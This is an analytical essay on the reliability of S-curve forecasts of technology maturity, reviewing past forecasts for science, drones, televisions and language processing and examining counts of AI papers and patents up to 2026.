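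In his reply to Marinakis and Walsh, published in *Forecasting* (2020), a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Modis says forecasters seldom attach error margins to their logistic fits, mostly because they have no theory for calculating them. But Debecker and Modis (1994) had already measured the margins by fitting some 35,000 curves to artificial data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* provides look-up tables for the error on each of the three parameters, based on how much of the curve the data cover, how precise each point is and how much confidence is required. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the fit gives the ceiling to within 20 percent, at 90 percent confidence. Modis's 2007 article puts the confidence at 95 percent.

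The rule of thumb applies only from the midpoint onwards, so it doesn't contradict Marinakis and Walsh. Modis disputes that the midpoint separates worthless estimates from sound ones. The uncertainty grows smoothly as the data cover less of the curve, and a forecast that states this uncertainty is useful. Wagenvoort's results support him, since the bias faded at 30 to 40 percent of the ceiling, with no particular change at 50 percent. They also support Marinakis and Walsh on the practical question, because an uncorrected estimate from the first few percent of the curve was usually badly wrong.

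The look-up tables are circular, which matters more than either position. To use them, a forecaster must know what share of the curve the data cover, and that share depends on the ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 10,000, the count has reached 2,500, and the fit returns a ceiling of 5,000. The data appear to cover half the curve, so the rule of thumb gives a margin of 20 percent, or 4,000 to 6,000, which excludes the true ceiling. An estimate that is too low therefore makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. The tables also assume a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the same peak in annual counts implies a ceiling more than a third higher, a larger difference than the 20 percent margin allows.

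Modis knows that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. Whatever program one uses, he writes, the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed". To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points, usually giving more weight to recent ones, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This moves the estimate in the right direction on average, but the forecaster chooses the size of the correction, so two forecasters with the same data could publish different ceilings. Modis accepts this and insists that good logistic forecasting needs judgement. Even with this adjustment, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. When critics pointed this out, he answered, correctly, that 18 percent was within the expected error, which illustrates how wide that error is even under favourable conditions.

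His wider defence is that a logistic forecast is justified for what he calls natural growth, in which something can multiply and competes for a limited resource, as a species does in its niche. Marketing managers used to ask him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how often that had happened in the period their data covered. They said many times, so he told them the forecast already allowed for it. He thought only an event unlike anything in the record, such as a nuclear war, would be grounds for doubting the curve.

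This is a good answer to the complaint that S-curves ignore competition, and it would apply equally well to the routine advances and disappointments of a research field. But it works only if the record is long enough to include the events that set the ceiling. Ten years of rapid early growth can include dozens of product launches but no shortage of customers. Modis also requires a limited resource, and it is unclear what that resource is for papers and patents.

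### Why a close fit is weak evidence

A high R², which published life-cycle studies often cite to answer doubts about the ceiling, is easy to get on a running total, as with Wang and colleagues' lubricant patents. R² measures the curve's errors against the spread of the data around their average, and a steeply rising total has a very large spread.

The table at the start of this section shows how little R² can change when the ceiling is wrong. When the first ten years of the smaller curve are used as the data, a curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.284 has an R² of 0.998. The true curve would score exactly 1, so a ceiling ten times too high lowers R² by only 0.002. An analyst who saw 0.998 would probably accept the fit without checking further.

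Using cumulative counts makes the problem worse. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, give or take 20 at random. After ten years the running total is 1,000, give or take about 63, so the error has shrunk from 20 percent to about 6 percent even though the total adds no information to the yearly counts. The errors in the running totals are also correlated, because one weak year lowers every later total by the same amount. Ordinary least-squares fitting assumes that errors in different years are independent, so it tends to give error margins that are too narrow when applied to running totals.

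Sandberg and colleagues quote a warning from Meade and Islam, two specialists in growth-curve forecasting, that measures of fit alone are inadequate guidance. Fit measures how well a curve matches past data, and curves with very different futures are nearly identical over those years. Choosing among formulas by R² can therefore mean choosing a ceiling based on differences in the third decimal place.

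Modis asks whether an S-curve should be fitted to the running total or to the yearly figures. R² can't settle this choice, which comes before the fitting. When he fitted logistic curves to Microsoft's revenue, the yearly figures gave a forecast of growth to a lasting plateau, while the cumulative figures gave a rise followed by a decline, like that of a product going out of fashion. Modis would fit the running total only for something that will eventually fill its niche and end, such as the sales of one product, and never for something that is here to stay, such as the Internet. By that test, a running total of papers suits a research topic that will exhaust itself but not a discipline that will go on publishing indefinitely. An analyst who fits the running total therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that the literature will eventually end.

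Fitting the curve without the last few years of data and checking its forecast against those years is a better test than R². But it still checks only a few years ahead, where a wrong ceiling causes little error. A sound test of a ceiling needs technologies whose growth curves are already complete.

### What can stand in for the missing data

Early counts do not reveal the ceiling, so forecasters need another source for it, and the simplest is direct knowledge. When the ceiling L is known, ln(y/(L − y)) from the derivation of the logistic curve plots as a straight line against time, and a standard regression gives nearly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and inflection point. This works for adoption when a forecaster can count the possible adopters, and for performance when physics sets the limit.

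Even a known ceiling can move. World energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since about 1960, so the ceiling for any energy technology rises too. Wagenvoort ignored this for solar and wind, arguing that they were growing by 20 to 30 percent a year and that the difference would matter only after 2050. That reasoning would be less safe for a literature whose growth had slowed to nearly the growth rate of the number of researchers.

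An analyst who does not know the ceiling can still test a range of possible values. Wagenvoort did this for the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, in which solar capacity rises from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 24.2 in 2050. Wagenvoort fixed the ceiling at each value, estimated the curve's other parameters from past data, and found that the scenario was unlikely for ceilings below 25 terawatts and would be reached ahead of schedule for higher ones. An analyst can do the same with publication counts by refitting the curve with the ceiling held at 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and so on, and reporting every value that fits about equally well. If a plain exponential with no ceiling also fits, the counts contain no usable evidence of saturation and do not justify assigning AI a stage on the curve.

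Past cases are a richer source of information about the ceiling. In a Bayesian forecast, the analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each parameter before seeing the new data, and updates it as the data come in. When the data are weak, as early data are about the ceiling, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, applied a model of this kind to the adoption of several digital technologies in several countries at once, so that longer records elsewhere can inform the estimates for a technology with a short record in one country.

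The largest attempt is in another chapter of Wagenvoort's thesis, written with three co-authors. They collected 1,362 time series and reduced them to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Each had reached at least 80 percent of its estimated ceiling, so the later part of the curve was known. One formula fitted the whole collection well:

y' = k · y · (1 − (y/L)^β), with β = 2/3

With β = 1 this would be the logistic curve. With β = 2/3 the inflection point comes at about 46 percent of the ceiling, so growth slows a little earlier and takes longer to approach the ceiling. After rescaling, this single shape accounted for 93 percent of the variation across the 120 technologies. That figure comes from curves fitted in hindsight, so it has the same weakness as any other R².

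The stronger evidence comes from backtests on the 68 technologies with enough early data. In these tests, the method was given only the data available at a past date. The team set priors for the growth rate and the noise from the range of values in the collection. Starting when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling, the typical forecast was within a factor of two of the actual value, in some cases up to a century ahead. Logistic forecasts were somewhat worse at every horizon. Gompertz forecasts were better in the short run, but much worse and strongly biased towards low values later on.

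A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. The raw forecasts fell slightly short of this because too many outcomes landed above the predicted range. The team widened the ranges by an amount estimated from the backtests, after which the ranges contained about the right share of outcomes. Estimating the adjustment from the same technologies it corrects could make the calibration look better than it is, but leaving out each technology in turn changed the result very little. A similar doubt applies to the value of β, which came from the complete curves of all 120 technologies.

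These results are the best evidence that early S-curve forecasting can be made useful. However, the collection contains only technologies that succeeded and whose growth eventually levelled off, so a forecast based on it assumes that the new technology will do the same. The forecasts also concern deployment, such as kilometres of canal or numbers of telephones. A prior for publication counts would need many literatures whose growth has already levelled off, counted the same way throughout, and their curves might not share one shape even though the deployment curves did.

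Without a known ceiling or a good set of past cases, an analyst can still give a range and its probability instead of a single figure. Modis points out that a margin quoted without a confidence level usually means 68 percent, so the true value falls outside it about one time in three. Wagenvoort and co-authors put wind power at between 12 and 63 percent of its eventual ceiling, with 90 percent probability and a median of 43. They put solar power, whose growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential with noise, at between 0.3 and 14 percent. With the usual cut-offs, these ranges mean that wind is either growing or mature and solar is either emerging or in early growth, whereas a single fitted curve would have given each technology one label.

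## How forecasts from counts turned out for earlier technologies

A forecast can be checked only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong and someone later repeats the count in the same way. Few published S-curve forecasts meet both conditions. The most famous, made sixty years ago about science as a whole, comes close.

### Price and the saturation of science

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science grows along a logistic curve and was about to leave the exponential part of it. The numbers of scientists and papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time and had risen by about five powers of ten. In the best-known passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he wrote that another two powers of ten were impossible because there would then be two scientists for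 every "man, woman, child, and dog", and so "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. He is more tentative in other passages, including an extract in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, where he calls it "just possible" that growth had already slowed and was about to stop.

Two years later, Price's *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further behind the old trend since about 1950. Price wrote that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, whatever the ceiling. He therefore expected the leading countries to reach a "virtual breakdown" between about 1980 and 1995. He expected the world total to go on doubling at its usual pace because developing countries would keep growing.

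The rule holds for a logistic curve. Going from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes ln(9)/k years, which is 3.2 times the initial doubling time of ln(2)/k, and neither depends on the ceiling L. But the rule gives only the length of the slowdown. Price still had to judge when it had begun, which is about as hard to do from early data as estimating the ceiling. This was particularly hard in the post-war years. Milojević, writing for the OECD, found that scientific output doubled in nine years just after the Second World War, its fastest pace between 1900 and 2020. This spurt may have created the appearance of a slowdown, since a return to the normal pace afterwards looks like saturation. Price thought instead that the recovery from the war had at first hidden a slowdown.

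His forecast for the world total has held up well. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined the running totals of four large databases up to 2018 and found that the total had grown by 5.08 percent a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years. They also compared a single logistic curve with a single exponential over the whole record, using a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. For all publications, the exponential scored 2,019 and the logistic 2,206. The logistic did slightly better in the physical and technical sciences. In every case, a chain of exponentials with different growth rates did much better than either.

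In that chain, growth slowed from 5.62 percent a year for most of the nineteenth century to 3.78 percent from 1881 to 1952, a period that included two depressions and two world wars. An analyst in the 1940s could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a sign that growth was nearing a ceiling, just before it picked up again.

In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call Price's forecast "strikingly false". They point to 3.5 million articles a year in mainstream scientific and medical journals, with no plateau, and credit the worldwide spread of universities for the growth. This is fair to Price's 1963 book but less so to his 1965 article, which forecast continued growth for the world as a whole and expected it to come from new countries. Even the date implied by the doomsday passage has not arrived yet. The total number of papers grew about fifteenfold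 between 1963 and 2018, or 5.08 percent a year, and at that rate it would reach Price's hundredfold increase in the mid-2050s.

The forecast for the leading countries did worse, at least for papers. Bornmann and colleagues found that Britain's total number of papers grew by 6.8 percent a year until 1959, by 8.65 percent until 1983 and by 6.42 percent after that. British growth sped up during the decades when Price expected it to decay, and it did not break down in the 1980s or 1990s.

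The physicist David Goodstein argued in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that Price was right. He counted American doctorates in physics, which rose from about 10 a year in 1900 to 1,000 in 1970 and then stayed near 1,000. The old trend implied 10,000 by 1994. He also noted that Price's trend line for scientific journals pointed to a million by 2000, when the world had about 40,000. The doctorate comparison is sound, but the journal comparison is exaggerated because Price's line counts every journal ever founded and the 40,000 are only those still publishing. Price himself thought that most journals with only one or two issues never published another.

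According to Goodstein, Price regarded the curve for journals as a stand-in for any measure of the size of science. But American physics doctorates stopped growing around 1970, while the world's papers kept doubling. A forecaster who had correctly found the ceiling on doctorates and applied it to papers would have been badly wrong. In their introduction to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Price's admirers Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield wrote that his methods had proved more consequential than his "provisional results".

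### Five technologies and their older twins

Garechana, Río-Belver and colleagues (2018), in *Using take-off phase data for forecasting the evolution of emergent technologies*, made five dated forecasts of the kind that an investor might use. They tried to get around the shortage of early data by borrowing the later part of the curve from an older technology:

1. They took patents up to 2016 for six technologies past their prime: magnetic tape, personal digital assistants, fax, cathode ray tubes, photocopiers and photographic film. They measured how fast each had grown during its take-off.
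2. They paired each new technology with the old one whose early growth was most similar.
3. They fitted a logistic curve to the old technology, using its present number of patents as the ceiling.
4. They kept the shape of that curve and changed the ceiling until the curve passed through the new technology's 2016 count.

They called a technology mature once its total was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

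| New technology | Older twin | Early growth factor, new and old | Mature in | Patents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | Personal digital assistant | 1.66 and 1.32 | 2030 | 166,888 |
| Blockchain | Personal digital assistant | 2.19 and 1.32 | 2032 | 36,628 |
| Drones | Fax | 1.06 and 0.84 | 2046 | 86,090 |
| Natural language processing | Fax | 0.84 and 0.84 | 2046 | 37,106 |
| Virtual reality | Fax | 2.11 and 1.50 | 2049 | 399,189 |

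The forecast maturity dates depend mostly on the older twin, the technology whose growth curve was used for the forecast. Drones and language processing have little in common, but both were matched to the fax machine and forecast to mature in 2046. The two technologies matched to the personal digital assistant have maturity dates within two years of each other. The new technology's own data affect the choice of twin and the height of the curve's ceiling, but four of the five matches were loose. Blockchain's growth factor was 2.19, while its twin's was 1.32.

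Language processing is the most interesting case because its match was exact, so the method should work there if it works anywhere. In 2017, a year after the data ended, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and language processing went from a specialism within computing to the basis of general-purpose AI systems. Fax never went through a comparable change. In Modis's terms, the record up to 2016 contained no event like the one that followed, so he would have had grounds to doubt the curve.

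The forecast of 2046 has not failed, however. It correctly implied that language processing was far from mature in 2016, though for the wrong reason. The patent count might pass the forecast ceiling of 37,106 decades early, but nobody can check this exactly, because Garechana and colleagues do not give their database, search terms or 2016 counts. Anyone repeating the search would also have to decide whether a patent on a customer-service chatbot belongs to language processing, a question that hardly arose in 2016.

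The researchers reject their own forecast of the ceiling for virtual reality as "irrational" and blame an abnormal spike in fax patents during the first three years of take-off. Their check on the method was therefore whether the answer looked absurd, and a ceiling a third as high might well have passed unnoticed. To fix this, they propose a larger sample of mature technologies, which is roughly what Wagenvoort and co-authors later assembled for deployment, with much better results.

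### Televisions and checkouts

Intepe and Koc forecast that 3D television patents would grow fast from about 2000 to 2020 and reach a ceiling of 477 in 2050. They wrote in 2012 that the 3D set was slowly becoming a household essential. LG and Sony, the last large manufacturers to offer 3D sets, stopped in 2017.

The patent forecast could still come true, since inventors may go on using the phrase "3D TV" for years, but as a guide to the technology it was wrong within five years. The count rose because manufacturers were developing sets after the success of 3D films, and it did not measure whether viewers wanted them. Intepe and Koc warned that an unexpected rival could overtake 3D television before it reached its limit. Instead, people kept buying ordinary sets.

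In a more useful test from the same study, Intepe and Koc fitted curves to three established television technologies twice, once with all the data and once with only the first half.

| Technology | First half ends | Ceiling from first half | Ceiling from all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD television | 1994 | 173 | 332 |
| LCD television | 2001 | 122 | 600 |
| LED television | 2003 | 20 | 65 |

All three early ceilings are too low, by factors of about two, five and three. Simulations of early fits show the same bias. The later ceilings are also estimates, so the true errors could be larger. Even so, the early fit for LCD television clearly failed. The full curve is steepest between 2007 and 2015, which puts the count near 300 by 2011, well above the early fit's ceiling of 122 patents.

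Daim and Suntharasaj forecast that American checkouts would take at least seven or eight years from 2009 to adopt radio-frequency tags. Barcodes are still the norm there in 2026, so the forecast was correct. But it set no upper limit, so it would hold even if the tags arrived in 2040 or never. It did rule out quick adoption, so it would have been useful to a retailer planning for 2012.

Intepe and Koc note that an often-cited 2006 study by Daim and colleagues applied growth curves to fuel cells, food safety and optical storage. Optical storage is the natural one to check against what happened, because streaming and flash memory have since replaced discs for most uses. Fuel cells still have no mass market. Food safety is a permanent public concern served by many technologies, so it is hard to see what would count as saturation.

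### Two forecasts for drones

Drones allow a comparison between independent forecasts. Altuntas and Aba (2022), in *Technology Forecasting of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technologies through Hierarchical S-Curves*, found 1,109 American patents up to April 2018. They fitted a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 4,332 patents, passes its midpoint in 2022 and reaches 99 percent of that ceiling in 2048. Garechana and colleagues forecast maturity in 2046 and a ceiling of 86,090.

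The two drone forecasts give nearly the same date, but their ceilings differ twentyfold. Altuntas and Aba searched only the titles and abstracts of American patents, so we would expect their total to be smaller. The agreement on dates means little, because one date comes from the history of the fax machine and the other from the early part of the drones' own curve, where the data barely constrain the date.

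To check their forecast, Altuntas and Aba fitted curves to the ten patent classes that appear most often among drone patents and averaged the parameters. This gave a saturation date of 2041, which they took as support. However, the classes are far broader than drones. One covers pictorial communication, including television, and contained 238,037 patents. The calculation of the 2041 date also mistakenly uses 2.43 as the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.61. With the correct value, the same equation gives 2061.

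Altuntas and Aba deserve credit for publishing their query, database and fitted parameters, which is unusual in this literature and makes their main forecast possible to check. Their curve implies a peak of about 200 new patents in 2022 and a total of about 2,900 by 2026. Rerunning the query would show whether patenting has followed the curve. They could have begun this check themselves. Their data stop in April 2018, they submitted the article in February 2021, and it appeared in January 2022, by which time more than three years of outcomes were available. The article does not compare those outcomes with the curve.

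### Technologies that boom twice

Most life-cycle studies assume that patenting rises once, peaks and declines. *Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull* (Schmoch, 2007) tested this against long records of patents, papers and markets. It found that 22 of 44 complex technologies had two distinct booms with a decline in between, according to the summary in *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies* (Schmoch and Thielmann, 2012).

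In the first boom, scientific exploration drives patenting. Companies then cut back because sales are disappointing relative to their research spending. The second boom centres on specific applications and comes after a breakthrough removes some obstacle. Industrial robots, for example, needed complex computer control. In robots and in immobilised enzymes (enzymes fixed to a solid support so factories can reuse them), the first peak came about 15 years after the first visible activity, and the second boom began about ten years after that.

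A single logistic curve fitted near a peak forecasts only decline in annual counts. For half of Schmoch's technologies, that forecast would have looked excellent for about a decade and then failed when a second boom came. His sample consists of complex technologies that draw on science, so the share with a second boom may be lower among simpler products. The share could also be higher than half, since some of the other 22 technologies may not yet have had their second boom when he looked. AI is the kind of technology he studied, and it has also had earlier booms and slumps.

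A forecaster could use the result by starting from roughly even odds that a first peak will be followed by another. Schmoch and Thielmann took a similar approach to nanotechnology, whose patent applications had begun to fall. They forecast a short pause and then a second steep rise, because governments were still raising funding and demand was strong. They advised against cutting public support in response to the decline.

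Their forecast has no date and no ceiling. The closest they come to a testable claim is that the dip would be shorter than in comparable fields, which could be proved wrong only after a decade or so. Even the start of the dip is uncertain, because two of their three searches put it four years apart. A count based on one patent-office code had been falling since 2005, while a broader keyword search kept rising strongly until 2007 and dipped only in 2009.

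### Whether papers come before patents

If papers reliably came before patents, a peak in papers would give early warning of a peak in patents, and forecasters would need growth curves less. *Beyond S-curves* uses this idea to justify forecasting from papers, citing research in which trends appeared in articles four to five years before patents and nine years before web searches and news. In Schmoch's long records, turning points in science also preceded those in technology, although market activity did not follow the same cycle.

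Järvenpää and colleagues found the expected order in only one of three technologies, but they compared first appearances, which one stray early document can shift by years. Schmoch compared peaks and troughs in whole series, which a single document affects less. Papers may well tend to lead patents at the turning points of science-based technologies, even though first appearances are a poor guide to the order.

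Nanotechnology did not follow the tendency for papers to stagnate before patents fall. Papers were still growing by 9 percent a year when patenting began to decline. Schmoch and Thielmann attribute this to public money, which went mainly to universities and research institutes. Heavy public funding can therefore keep paper counts growing, and so remove the early warning of a decline, in the fields governments care most about.

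### Three-year forecasts against simpler methods

The studies so far cover a handful of cases each, while *Beyond S-curves* compares forecasting methods across 148 arXiv subject categories, using monthly counts of uploaded papers. For each category, the researchers fitted an S-curve to only the first third or first two thirds of the record, then forecast the next three years. They did the same with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that here predicts each month from the previous month and the latest forecasting error. The third method was a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order and learns patterns from many series at once.

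The table gives the percentage error of each method on the categories that the researchers kept out of the network's training.

| Data available | Error | S-curve | ARIMA | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Mean | 5,876% | 60% | 43% |
| First third | Median | 43% | 52% | 32% |
| First two thirds | Mean | 35% | 50% | 39% |
| First two thirds | Median | 23% | 27% | 25% |

The huge mean error comes from a few very bad fits. Where a category had shown no real growth yet, the fitting program could place the start of an exponential rise at the very end of the data. This didn't worsen the fit, but it predicted a boom that never came. If a category receives 5 papers a month and the curve predicts 300, the error is 5,900 percent. Early fits in this study therefore erred by being far too high, while the television fits were too low. Wagenvoort's least-squares simulations produced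 both kinds of error.

The researchers conclude that a simple ARIMA model is preferable to an S-curve, but their figures support this only if the priority is avoiding very large errors. In the typical case the S-curve beat ARIMA at both stages, and with two thirds of the record it had the lowest percentage errors of the three methods. A forecaster who plotted each fit and discarded the implausible ones, as Modis recommends, might have avoided most of the very large errors.

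The network's advantage is also less secure than it looks, because it was tested on only about fifteen categories. The researchers split the data by category, not by date, so the network trained on the complete records of other fields, including the years it later had to forecast. It could have learned how arXiv as a whole grew in those years, which no real forecaster would have known. Under the strict definition of a backtest, only the S-curve and ARIMA were backtested.

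Even when fitted to most of the record, every method was typically off by more than 20 percent after only three years. These results don't test estimates of the ceiling, because the ceiling makes little difference over so short a period.

### Fits made after the event

Researchers have successfully fitted S-curves to many records that already existed. *Beyond S-curves* mentions the number of nuclear tests, the population of Japan, the founding of American universities, the spread of electric generators and Andersen's 56 groups of patents. These fits are good evidence that S-shapes are common, but no evidence that anyone could have drawn the right curve in advance. *Beyond S-curves* adds that no quantitative study has yet confirmed that every field of technology ends up following an S-curve, least of all information technology.

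One reason for the lack of scored forecasts is that the dates are so distant. Many people who publish a maturity date of 2046 or 2050 will have stopped working by then, and journals have little reason to print routine updates showing that a curve is drifting. Forecasters could make scoring much easier by publishing their search query and the count they expect for each of the next five years. Readers could then drop a forecast that misses its third-year count by half, without waiting until 2046.

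Judging the method by its early record is a little unfair, since most of the failures come from curves fitted to young technologies, and careful defenders such as Modis already treat such fits as highly uncertain. The next maturity date is 2030, when Garechana and colleagues forecast that the total number of patents on 3D printing will be growing by less than 1 percent a year.

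## What AI's publication and patent counts show up to 2026

Like half of the technologies in Schmoch's sample, AI has boomed more than once. The field emerged in the mid-1950s, and programs that proved theorems and played draughts attracted generous funding, which the American and British governments cut in the 1970s. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists, but that market collapsed around 1987. The present boom began in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

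The two slumps are hard to find in the counts that analysts now use, mostly because the series start too late. arXiv opened in 1991, and its yearly totals for computer science go back only to 1993. *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D'Alessandro, 2025) traces AI patent families from 1980 to 2021, which covers the whole expert-systems boom, but the turning point it reports is the sharp rise after 2012. The earlier waves do show up in Jin and colleagues' list of well-known AI systems, which goes back to 1950.

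Recent growth also makes earlier slumps hard to see. In a 2019 study of AI, WIPO counted nearly 340,000 inventions since the 1950s, more than half of which had appeared since 2013. On a chart scaled to fit the 2010s, even a halving of output in 1988 would be barely visible. A keyword search, however, could exaggerate a slump, because many researchers avoided the name "AI" after the 1980s and published similar work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Data from 2008 or 2013 onwards cover a single boom, so an analyst who fits a curve to them has no example of how AI's counts behave when interest falls.

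### Computer science papers on arXiv

arXiv publishes a page of monthly totals for every year, such as *Article statistics for 2025*. The table gives the number of new papers whose main category is computer science. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the row above.

| Year | New papers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 254 | | |
| 1998 | 317 | 8% | 9.4 years |
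| 2004 | 911 | 19% | 3.9 years |
| 2011 | 7,886 | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 2013 | 13,659 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 2018 | 38,163 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2019 | 47,408 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 2020 | 59,288 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 9% | 8.3 years |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 25% | 3.1 years |

These totals cover all of computer science, including cryptography, databases and networks. Machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics have driven much of the growth since 2015, but the table can't show how much.

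The early rows mostly reflect computer scientists starting to use arXiv. According to *Article statistics for 1998*, 129 of that year's 317 papers arrived in September, when arXiv opened a dedicated computing repository. The practice of posting papers there kept spreading long afterwards, so some of the later growth also comes from researchers sharing work that they would once have published only in journals or conference proceedings.

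Between 2011 and 2025 the yearly total grew about seventeenfold, or 23 percent a year. Percentage growth can only fall on a logistic curve, but here it fell from 36 to 23 percent, held steady, dropped to 9 percent and then rose to 25. The pandemic is the most likely cause of the dip, since it gave people time to write up finished work in 2020 and then interrupted the collection of new data. Someone looking at the series at the end of 2022 could reasonably have thought that growth was running out, but the yearly total nearly doubled over the next three years.

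Part of that dip may not be real, because arXiv's totals can rise long after the year has ended. An older copy of *Article statistics for 2019* gives 3,036 papers for January 2019, while the current version gives 3,219, 6 percent more. In January 2022, arXiv's total for 2021 was 60,989, only 3 percent above the current figure for 2020. A similar revision to the 2021 total would raise that growth to about 9 percent.

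The full-year total for 2026 won't be available until January 2027. According to *Monthly Submissions* (2026), arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions across all subjects by 12 March, nearly a million of them since the end of 2021. *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026) lists 4,580 entries in the Artificial Intelligence category. That count can't extend the table because the category is one of about 40 in computer science and its listing includes papers whose main category is another one.

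### AI papers and AI patents

The best-known count of AI papers comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and sorts them with software that reads titles and abstracts. The software looks for any of 15,000 computer science topics, infers related topics from the wording, and then removes outliers. By this count, AI papers in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. That is growth of 9 percent a year, which doubles the number of papers about every eight years.

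The number of AI papers grew 6.3 percent in 2024, although late indexing may raise that figure. AI already made up 40.9 percent of all computer science papers in the catalogue, so it cannot keep growing faster than the rest of the field for very long.

Patents have grown much faster than publications. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, counts 209,518 AI applications filed worldwide in 2025. Over the past decade, applications grew 29 percent a year, or roughly thirteenfold, and grants grew 35 percent a year, or roughly twentyfold. The 2025 AI Index reports similar growth in grants, from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023, or about 30 percent a year.

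In the United States, AI patent applications and grants rose steeply from 2018 to 2023 and have since levelled off. If the running total of American patents follows a logistic curve, a level annual count means the total is near the curve's midpoint. The global figures don't show whether the same thing is happening elsewhere, because a ten-year average can hide a slowdown in the last two years.

The mix of American AI patent applications also changed while the total stayed level. Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, rose from 7 to 15 percent of applications between IFI CLAIMS's previous study and this one. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, stayed at about 16 percent. IFI CLAIMS reports that generative AI applications in the United States have grown by 29 percent a year. Since both their share and the total held steady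 between the two studies, most of that growth must have come earlier.

The companies that file the most AI patent applications are not always the leaders in AI. Samsung filed the most in 2025, with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. OpenAI filed 35 and Anthropic 8, together about 0.02 percent of the world total. IFI CLAIMS found no patents covering the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology, and none at all held by xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, prefers trade secrets.

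### What counts as AI

Two counts of AI papers for the same year can differ by more than a decade's growth. Three successive editions of the AI Index reported how many AI papers were published worldwide in 2010 and 2021.

| Edition | Papers in 2010 | Papers in 2021 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162,000 | 334,000 | 7% |
| 2023 | 200,000 | 496,000 | 9% |
| 2024 | 88,000 | about 240,000 | 10% |

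Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supplied the data for all three editions of the AI Index, but its databases and its method of identifying AI papers changed between editions. Someone who took the 2021 total from the 2023 edition and the 2022 total, a little over 240,000, from the 2024 edition would conclude that AI research had halved in a year. The AI Index changed again in 2025, when it switched to OpenAlex.

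The growth rates in the table agree more closely than the totals do, which is somewhat reassuring because a steady undercount doesn't change the estimated stage of growth. The agreement is still loose, since the unrounded rates correspond to doubling times of about 7.5 to 10.5 years.

Changing the source matters much more. In 2013 OpenAlex held about seven times as many AI papers as arXiv received in all of computer science. arXiv's yearly total then grew tenfold by 2025, while the OpenAlex count grew to two and a half times its 2013 level by 2024. That is a doubling every three and a half years on arXiv and every eight years in OpenAlex. Neither rate is wrong, but arXiv's mixes the growth of research with the spread of preprints, so the OpenAlex rate is probably closer to the growth of the literature.

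Smaller counting choices also affect the growth rate. arXiv separately counts cross-lists, which are papers from other subjects that their authors also file under computer science. There were 12,154 in *Article statistics for 2020* and 15,395 in 2025. Including them lowers the average growth between those years from 18 to 16 percent. Figures can also conflict within a single report. The text of the 2026 AI Index puts journals at 62.8 percent of AI papers in 2024, but its chart shows 124,000 journal papers, which would be 48 percent of the total.

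To identify AI patents, D'Alessandro trained classifiers instead of relying only on keywords or patent-office classes. The procedure used 221 characteristic phrases from the scientific literature on AI to collect a core set of patents. It then added related patents, sampled unrelated ones as counterexamples, and trained a language model to tell the two groups apart. The resulting classifiers scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged patents that concern AI) and recall (the share of AI patents that the classifier finds).

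A high F1 score does not guarantee an accurate total. A score of 0.875 could come from a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 97 percent, which would make the count about 20 percent too high. If the two figures were swapped, the count would be about 17 percent too low. The error is also unlikely to stay constant. D'Alessandro warns that a fixed definition falls behind as new subfields appear. Keywords chosen in 2015, for example, would not have included "prompt engineering".

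What counts as AI is just as uncertain. D'Alessandro trained separate classifiers for learning and symbolic systems and for robotics and autonomous systems, and found that patenting grew faster in the first group. Including robotics in the total will therefore make AI look more mature and its growth slower. D'Alessandro also kept only patent families with at least one application at the American or European patent office or at WIPO, which leaves out inventions protected only in China.

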